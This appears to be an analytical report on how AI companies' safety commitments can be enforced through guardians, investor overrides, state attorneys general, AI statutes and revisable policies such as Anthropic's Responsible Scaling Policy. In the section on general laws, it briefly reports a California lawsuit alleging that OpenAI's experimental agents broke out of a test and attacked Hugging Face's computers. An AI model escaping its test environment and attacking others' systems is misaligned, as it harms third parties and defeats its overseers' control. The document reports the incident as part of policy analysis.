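Founders could also make the guardians parties to the agreement. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had to sue in the name of a company that their opponent owned, and most of their case failed for that reason. If the guardians sign, they can enforce the promises in their own names. The evidence is only one trial judge's reading of one company's contract, but both precautions are easy to take at the start.

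### How far the case supports the argument

Fried and Reiter base their argument on three companies, and guardians failed at two of them. They concede that guardians might work well elsewhere for a time, or even indefinitely. Even Ben & Jerry's can count as 20 years of success followed by about five of failure. Fried answered this kind of objection in his interview with Gioino by saying that founders have to imagine successors who are "not as congenial" as the people in office now. Nobody in 2000 expected the board to fight Unilever over Israel. His reply is a good reason not to judge Anthropic's trust by its current trustees, but it applies equally to the founders and investors who might overrule them.

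The board's mission was also worded so loosely that a reasonable person could read it as either covering or excluding the decision on Israel. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside it. The merger documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows, and the company's articles described the mission as "nonpartisan". But the same articles also referred to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and according to the directors' brief, Ben & Jerry's took public positions on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before the sale.

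If Fried and Reiter are right about the mission's limits, the directors exceeded their mandate. An arbitrator who could rule on that question within weeks would have been a more precise remedy than letting Unilever dismiss the directors. A narrow safety commitment, such as holding back any model that fails a named test, would give guardians less room to exceed their mandate. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic refer to the benefit of humanity, which is vaguer than anything in Ben & Jerry's documents.

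Sales in Israel continued because Unilever had operational control and transferred the business over the directors' objections. One could therefore blame the guardians' defeat on too little power as easily as on their own actions. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. They also point out that OpenAI's guardians had full legal control of the business and still failed. This is evidence against the claim that more formal power would have been enough, but it is also evidence that guardians face strong pressure even when investors cannot remove them.

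Investors' losses also don't show that the board pursued its mission wrongly. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen says the dispute was about whether the company would "take stands that not everybody agrees with". Such stands will sometimes cost money, and Unilever knew Ben & Jerry's politics when it bought the company. Guardians who hold back a profitable AI model will also cost investors money, even if they are right to do so. Fried and Reiter accept this, and say they do not know whether society is better off if investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians.

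Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not say which dispute it was or which side called him. Readers can check much of the paper's account of events against the court filings and press reports it cites, but its judgements, including the view that the Israel decision fell outside the mission, call for more caution.

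### How an override works without a vote

An investor override is supposed to restrain guardians mainly through the threat of removal. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back down when investors strongly dislike their plans, because the guardians do not want to lose their positions.

Suppose that holders of 80% of the votes can remove a company's guardians, who want to hold back a new model. Few investors would organise a vote over a one-month delay that reduced the company's value by 1%, but nearly all would do so over a permanent ban that reduced it by 40%. The longest delay that holders of more than a fifth of the votes would tolerate lies somewhere in between, perhaps at six months. Guardians who can guess that limit will stop there, so the investors' power to remove them determines the length of the delay even though no vote takes place.

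The power to remove the guardians limits what investors can lose, so they may be more willing to buy shares. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino notes that two senior people who left OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, founded companies without guardians. But investors have sometimes accepted the risk. OpenAI told its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion.

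### Why it also weakens reasonable guardians

Whether investors use an override depends on what the guardians' decision costs them, whatever the reasons for it. One group of guardians might block a harmless model out of stubbornness, while another might block a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. If each decision costs investors $50 billion, they have much the same financial reason to vote against both groups.

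They would treat the two cases somewhat differently, because a disaster could ruin the company, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of businesses would lose money across its whole portfolio in a pandemic. But most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company and have no vote. Reasonable guardians know this and may back off too, particularly when a release is worth a great deal. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

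Outsiders may not notice when that happens. If an AI company's trustees never clash with its investors, they may agree with every release, or they may have learned which objections would get them removed. Fried calls Anthropic's arrangement untested and suggests that other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years, but even that many years without a clash could have either explanation.

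The history of Ben & Jerry's is little guide to how an override would have worked there, because Unilever owned all the shares and would have been the supermajority by itself. With an override, it could have dismissed the board in 2008 for trying to save the Waterbury factory. An override restrains investors only when ownership is spread widely enough that they have to persuade one another.

### Narrower overrides

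Founders can give investors a remedy without giving them control of the mission. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, holders of two-thirds of the shares that the OpenAI Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite". That weakness may help protect a safety commitment, because investors can remove a director they can't work with but can't choose a replacement who will approve the next release.

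A trust could adopt a similar rule for its trustees and let an independent body, such as a panel of universities, choose the replacements. It could also require investors to show an arbitrator that the trustees had acted outside their mandate before removing them, which would protect trustees who made an expensive decision for a good reason.

Another option is to delay the effect of a vote to remove the guardians by a year, so that investors could not use it to rush out a particular model. The delay would also protect unreasonable guardians. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week after the announcement about Israel, according to Gioino, and under this rule its investors would have had to wait another 51 weeks for a removal to take effect.

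## The case for leaving enforcement to the state

The people who write a private arrangement, or their successors, can usually agree to change it, but they cannot change a statute themselves. A law that requires safety tests before a release still applies when a company's chief executive changes, and a new one who dislikes it has to persuade a legislature in public rather than a few directors in private. The law can also bind competitors, so a leader has less excuse to break a promise on the grounds that waiting would only help a less careful rival.

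Two former OpenAI directors came to favour regulation after trying to govern the company themselves. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned. In The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and urged governments to regulate AI companies. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller firms. Because they lost the dispute, they have a motive to blame the structure more than their own handling of it. But their board had full legal power over the business, and few people have tested private governance of an AI company as hard as they did.

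In 2026 OpenAI itself urged California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners who want closer oversight of the company.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit business that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health and education, but it would have lost control of the business.

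Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May the company dropped the main feature of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it replied that the petition rested on serious misconceptions.

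The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also said that it made its decision after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, which supports the department's account even though public officials like to claim credit. Musk's lawsuit was pending at the time and may have added to the pressure.

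After five more months of negotiation over the details, both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a company whose investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

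### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta set out his conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Jennings included similar conditions in her Statement of No Objection.

#### Safety decisions

On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to release a model because a delay would cost investors $10 billion therefore breaks the company's charter. An Anthropic director could lawfully give that loss some weight.

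But directors seldom have to admit such a motive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has described broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. A board that believes this can approve most releases on the grounds that they serve the mission. OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out a year after the deal.

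#### Directors

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or create new shares that vote on directors.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so they are largely supervising themselves. Both states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Those two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

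Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did briefly dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which is at least a partial exception.

#### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. Anthropic's trust has no comparable veto.

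The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for two delays and caused others by requesting more data, and that management had not pushed back. His testimony is encouraging, but it lacked the detail outsiders would need to judge whether the delays hurt the company much. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors get, but he and his colleagues still have to know which further questions to ask.

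#### Notice, access and remedies

The Foundation must give Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. It must give the same notice before it or the company moves its headquarters out of California. Bonta may hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year.

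An attorney general who dislikes a change cannot veto it, but has three weeks' notice in which to negotiate or go to court. The two sides agreed to take disputes to the superior court in San Francisco and set no fine for a breach. California would probably ask the court to order compliance, or rely on its wider powers over charities, which it expressly kept.

Most of the Foundation's rights also last only as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give those shares up. Giving them up would almost certainly require notice, because it would change who controls the company. But a change to the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions is not clearly among those that require notice to California, although Delaware is entitled to advance notice of any significant change in governance.

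#### A stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to list its shares (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027, according to a Russian report of his remarks (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*).

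A listing need not weaken the Foundation, because the public could buy shares that carry no right to elect directors. But a company preparing to list often rewrites its charter and changes its share classes. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to OpenAI's charter. It asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's right of approval would survive the listing.

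### Why the states had this power

Jennings and Bonta could bargain because OpenAI began as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In California, the attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those that out-of-state nonprofits hold there. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the value of the assets at stake above $300 billion.

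OpenAI also faced a deadline. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, had led a funding round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring past that date. The attorneys general therefore had the most influence while OpenAI needed their agreement, and they have less now that the restructuring is complete.

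Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general can demand similar conditions in return for letting it restructure. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but few judges would dissolve a company of Anthropic's size over one early release.

Laws that apply to every business are more useful. If a company advertises a safety practice it does not follow, a state can sue it for deceiving the public. Florida relied on this kind of law when it sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

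In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI after its experimental AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community). Neither claim requires the defendant to be a charity, so California could bring a similar case against Anthropic. OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

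California wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total could be large, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, because each misleading communication counted as a separate violation.

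These general laws protect a safety commitment only indirectly. As under securities fraud law, a company that openly withdraws its promise before breaking it has deceived nobody. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, but the state has to show that the company's conduct threatens the public, which is much easier after an accident. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

### Statutes written for AI

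California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to turning a company's own safety commitment into law. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Such risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that breaks its own plan, hides a serious incident or makes a false statement that the law forbids can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

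New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
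| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### Fines and revenue

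Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, it earned enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation roughly every 16 minutes, and New York's $3 million fine about every 48 minutes. The European maximum is about 11 days' revenue for any company that large. For Anthropic, that would be nearly $1 billion even if its revenue only stayed level in the second half of the year.

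Even the European fine might be too small. In the earlier example of a forfeitable bond, a company with $60 billion in annual revenue gained $1.97 billion by skipping a 60-day halt. The largest European fine it could face would be $1.8 billion, so it would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. California would have to prove about 7,300 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to reach the $7.3 billion that the example required.

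A company that breaks the law risks more than a fine. Investors and customers may react badly to a finding against it, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal documents. European officials can also withdraw a model, which could cost the company far more than the fine. But the two American statutes rely mostly on disclosure, and neither lets officials hold back a model simply because they think it is too dangerous.

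#### When the company writes the rule

SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its safety plan, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A new leader who wants to release a model that the plan forbids can change the plan first. Publishing the change may embarrass the company, but California cannot punish it for breaking a promise it has already withdrawn.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, and OpenAI has shown another way to limit the law's reach. Its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stopping development of a model that reaches certain critical capabilities until safeguards are ready. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version that omits the commitment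 to stop. The new framework also replaces a commitment to outside testing with a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI has not withdrawn the older policy, but it can argue that the state may enforce only the newer one.

Even the narrower promises can be hard for outsiders to enforce. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. Even if the watchdog is right, it cannot sue under SB 53 and has to persuade the attorney general to do so.

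#### The White House accord

A public commitment between companies and the government can lack legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

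The accord sets no penalty for leaving, and no one can sue a company that does. In the compliance condition, L is therefore close to zero apart from the damage to the company's reputation. A successor who never signed the accord may also feel little moral obligation to follow it. But if a company falsely told customers or investors that it was complying, they or a state might have a claim for deception.

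### Too few staff

A state attorney general's office handles everything from consumer fraud to criminal appeals and has few people who can evaluate an AI model. Jennings's office needed more than a year to review OpenAI's restructuring and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California can charge the Foundation for experts only when they review changes that require 21 days' notice. The memorandum provides no money for checking whether a particular model is safe to release.

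Legislators could fund more staff for an AI regulator by charging AI companies fees. The federal agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money this way. More staff would not guarantee better information, though. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public information and heavily edited messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

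### Political discretion

An official with the power to sue can choose not to use it, and California has a great deal to lose by driving AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

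The October 2025 deal reflects that interest. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its safety commitments. Staying in the state doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model. California, like the OpenAI Foundation, gains when the business grows, and it has less reason to confront a company it has worked to keep.

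Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI a year later, so the money did not stop him. A company would also find it difficult to win over every attorney general, because they belong to different parties and their states depend on AI to different degrees. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that 42 of them were investigating OpenAI together. But their independence from one another also makes it easier for an ambitious official to bring a weak case for publicity, which could cost a careful company as much as a careless one.

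### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law, and the Trump administration wants it to. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues in response that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

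Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The leading proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53. In November 2026 one of the House bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

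The technology industry objects that a company can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Its trade group estimates that a single national standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. A single strict federal law would meet the industry's objection and still bind a company's later leaders, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave the public less protected than it is now.

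The administration can also discourage a state law without overriding it. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling a Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Even the original FRONTIER Act would have preserved laws that apply to businesses generally. California could probably have continued its unfair competition and nuisance claims, and both states could probably have kept their powers over charities. The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring may therefore be safer from Congress than SB 53. Congress cannot change the European rules, although American officials could press Europe to relax them.

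### Laws that change with governments

Governments are as prone to time inconsistency as company leaders are. A state may pass a strict AI law while the industry is small, then find the law expensive once thousands of jobs and a large share of its tax revenue depend on AI. New York's legislature approved an AI bill with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one that relies mainly on notices to the public.

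Elections can also strengthen the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month and took over the attorney general's office in five more states. Many of the winners had campaigned for closer control of technology companies. In its forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects new bills on AI safety but considers their scope and timing uncertain because Trump will still be president.

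A law can be repealed, but it is harder to undo than most company policies. A board can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon, whereas repealing a state law usually requires majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature, and opponents have months to organise. A new leader seeking repeal would also need luck, since the political mood might turn against the company before the bill passed.

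The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring lack that protection, because no legislature voted on them. OpenAI and the attorney general of California can end the memorandum whenever both agree in writing. A future attorney general who wanted the company's goodwill could agree to that without holding a public hearing.

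## The case for keeping safety commitments open to revision

Bonds, guardians and statutes all make a safety promise harder to abandon. That is a drawback if the promise was a mistake, or if being the only company to keep it would let a careless rival take the lead. Some people therefore think founders should leave their successors room to change the rules.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

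### What Anthropic promised

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, each with required safeguards. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

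At that time, Anthropic rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models would make its own acceptable, writing that such reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". It said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first.

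By May 2025 the exception was wider. Anthropic said in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment to pause otherwise remained in version 2.2, the last before the rewrite.

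### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list contains the more demanding safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the July 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can show they have contained the catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

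Both promises cover only extremely capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The default has changed too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards, unless it could point to a careless rival. Under the new policy, it may continue unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it no longer has to pause.

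### Anthropic's reasons

Some of the earlier revisions show why a company might want to change its rules. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months. By October 2024 it had found that this schedule made staff concentrate on testing often instead of well, so it extended the interval to six months. It had also planned to apply stricter safeguards to any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It later decided that models with this level of ability were not dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. If the founders had made the 2023 rules unchangeable, Anthropic would have had to keep both requirements.

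Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the much larger change that February. One was that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

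Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the company doubted that it could provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. He thought it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to do either alone. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. He is married to the company's president, Daniela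 Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in it.

Karnofsky also thought the old rules were harming the company's assessment of risk. This is a serious concern. If calling a model dangerous could halt the business for years, the people assessing it have a strong reason to conclude that it is safe. Under a less drastic rule, they might report test results more honestly.

He argued that a promise can be useful without being unbreakable, because companies want to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. His main example was Anthropic's work to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believed they would have achieved less without the policy. But he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The safeguards were also affordable, so the example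 gives little reason to expect that embarrassment would be enough to make a company accept a pause lasting years.

### The critics' reply

Critics replied that Anthropic had abandoned the promise when keeping it became expensive. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. According to Firstpost, Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

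Several people objected in replies to Karnofsky's post. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The commenter argued that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they did not. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes, and that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of people relying on the promise.

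The 2025 footnote strengthens the critics' case. Anthropic said it wanted to prepare for a situation in which it paused while less careful rivals carried on, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The footnote already allowed an exception for that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the general promise and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and before any model had forced it to choose. It could instead have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, which outsiders would have found harder to notice. Anthropic said it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

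Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a safeguard that applied only to new leaders would not have covered the withdrawal. The timing also fits the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. By 2026 other companies had adopted similar policies and legislators had drawn on them, so the promise had already brought Anthropic much of what it wanted. But an honest reassessment could have come at the same time, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

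### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses much the same problem. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if the company rigorously confirms that another developer has produced a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

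This clause is closer to Anthropic's 2025 footnote than to version 3.0, because the original safeguards apply until OpenAI finds a reason to reduce them. It is stricter than the footnote in one respect, since Anthropic did not promise to remain safer than the rival. But safeguards "stronger than the other developer's" could still be weak if that developer has almost none. OpenAI also decides whether it has met the conditions, so managers who want to release a model would be judging their own reasons for reducing its safeguards.

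### A two-company example

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or continue. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company by its own standards, including profit and safety.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company continues | 2 each | 4 for the company, 0 for its rival |
| Company pauses | 0 for the company, 4 for its rival | 3 each |

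If the rival continues, the company gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. Either way, it does better by continuing, and so does its rival. So they both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if they both paused.

The company makes itself worse off if it binds itself to pause alone. The rival knows that the company will pause, so the rival continues and gets 4, while the company gets 0.

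The company could instead bind itself to pause if its rival does and to continue otherwise. The rival can no longer get 4, because the company will copy whatever it does. The rival now gets 3 for pausing and 2 for continuing, so it pauses.

#### Verification and penalties

The rival could still announce a pause and continue in secret. Suppose there is a chance *d* that the company finds out early enough to resume work before it falls behind, which leaves both with 2. If it does not find out, the rival gets 4. The rival's expected score from cheating is

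2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*

An honest pause is worth 3, so a company does better by cheating unless *d*, the chance of early detection, is greater than one half. Above that threshold, the risk of detection keeps both companies honest without a fine.

If the company finds out only after the rival has taken the lead, resuming work comes too late to deter the rival. The rival gains 1 point by cheating, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1 point. If the arrangement is certain to survive and there is a 40% chance of proving the breach and collecting, the compliance condition requires a penalty of more than 2.5 points. The company that made the conditional promise must also face a penalty, because it too can gain a point by cheating once its rival has paused.

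#### What the scores assume

The example assumes that a company achieves nothing by pausing alone. One of Karnofsky's critics argued that public support for a pause depends partly on what AI companies say about it. If a lone pause had a chance *q* of persuading the rival to join, its average payoff would be 3*q*, which exceeds the payoff of 2 from continuing when *q* is above two-thirds. A company could test this without losing much by pausing for a month and resuming if nobody followed.

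Karnofsky doubted that such a policy would lead any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026 shows that companies will sometimes accept a delay without waiting for their rivals. But delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than the years-long pause he had in mind.

The scores also cover only the two companies, and an outcome worth 2 to each of them could be far worse for the public. Another critic pointed out that a careful company that matches a careless rival's speed may lose the caution that made its lead worth protecting. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race is therefore stronger if the company can show that it still takes burdensome precautions its rivals do not.

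### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would accept them too.

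Anthropic took a similar position in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop", meaning to use its AI to build better AI. A coordinated slowdown would probably restrict that work, so Anthropic has told investors to expect the company to pursue it as long as its rivals do.

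This is a reasonable position for a company facing the choices in the example. But a company that never intended to slow down could also promise to pause if everyone else did, because it would never have to pause if another developer was sure to refuse. Outsiders could take the offer more seriously if Anthropic named the rivals that would have to join and specified what each would limit, such as the computing power it uses to train a model. If every developer has to join, the least careful one can prevent the pause. A company could instead promise to pause once the developers with most of the industry's computing power had agreed.

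Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept evaluators, who could help with verification, but these pledges do not commit either company to a pause or set a penalty for cheating. An agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break antitrust law, so the companies would probably need government approval.

### Who has to agree to a revision

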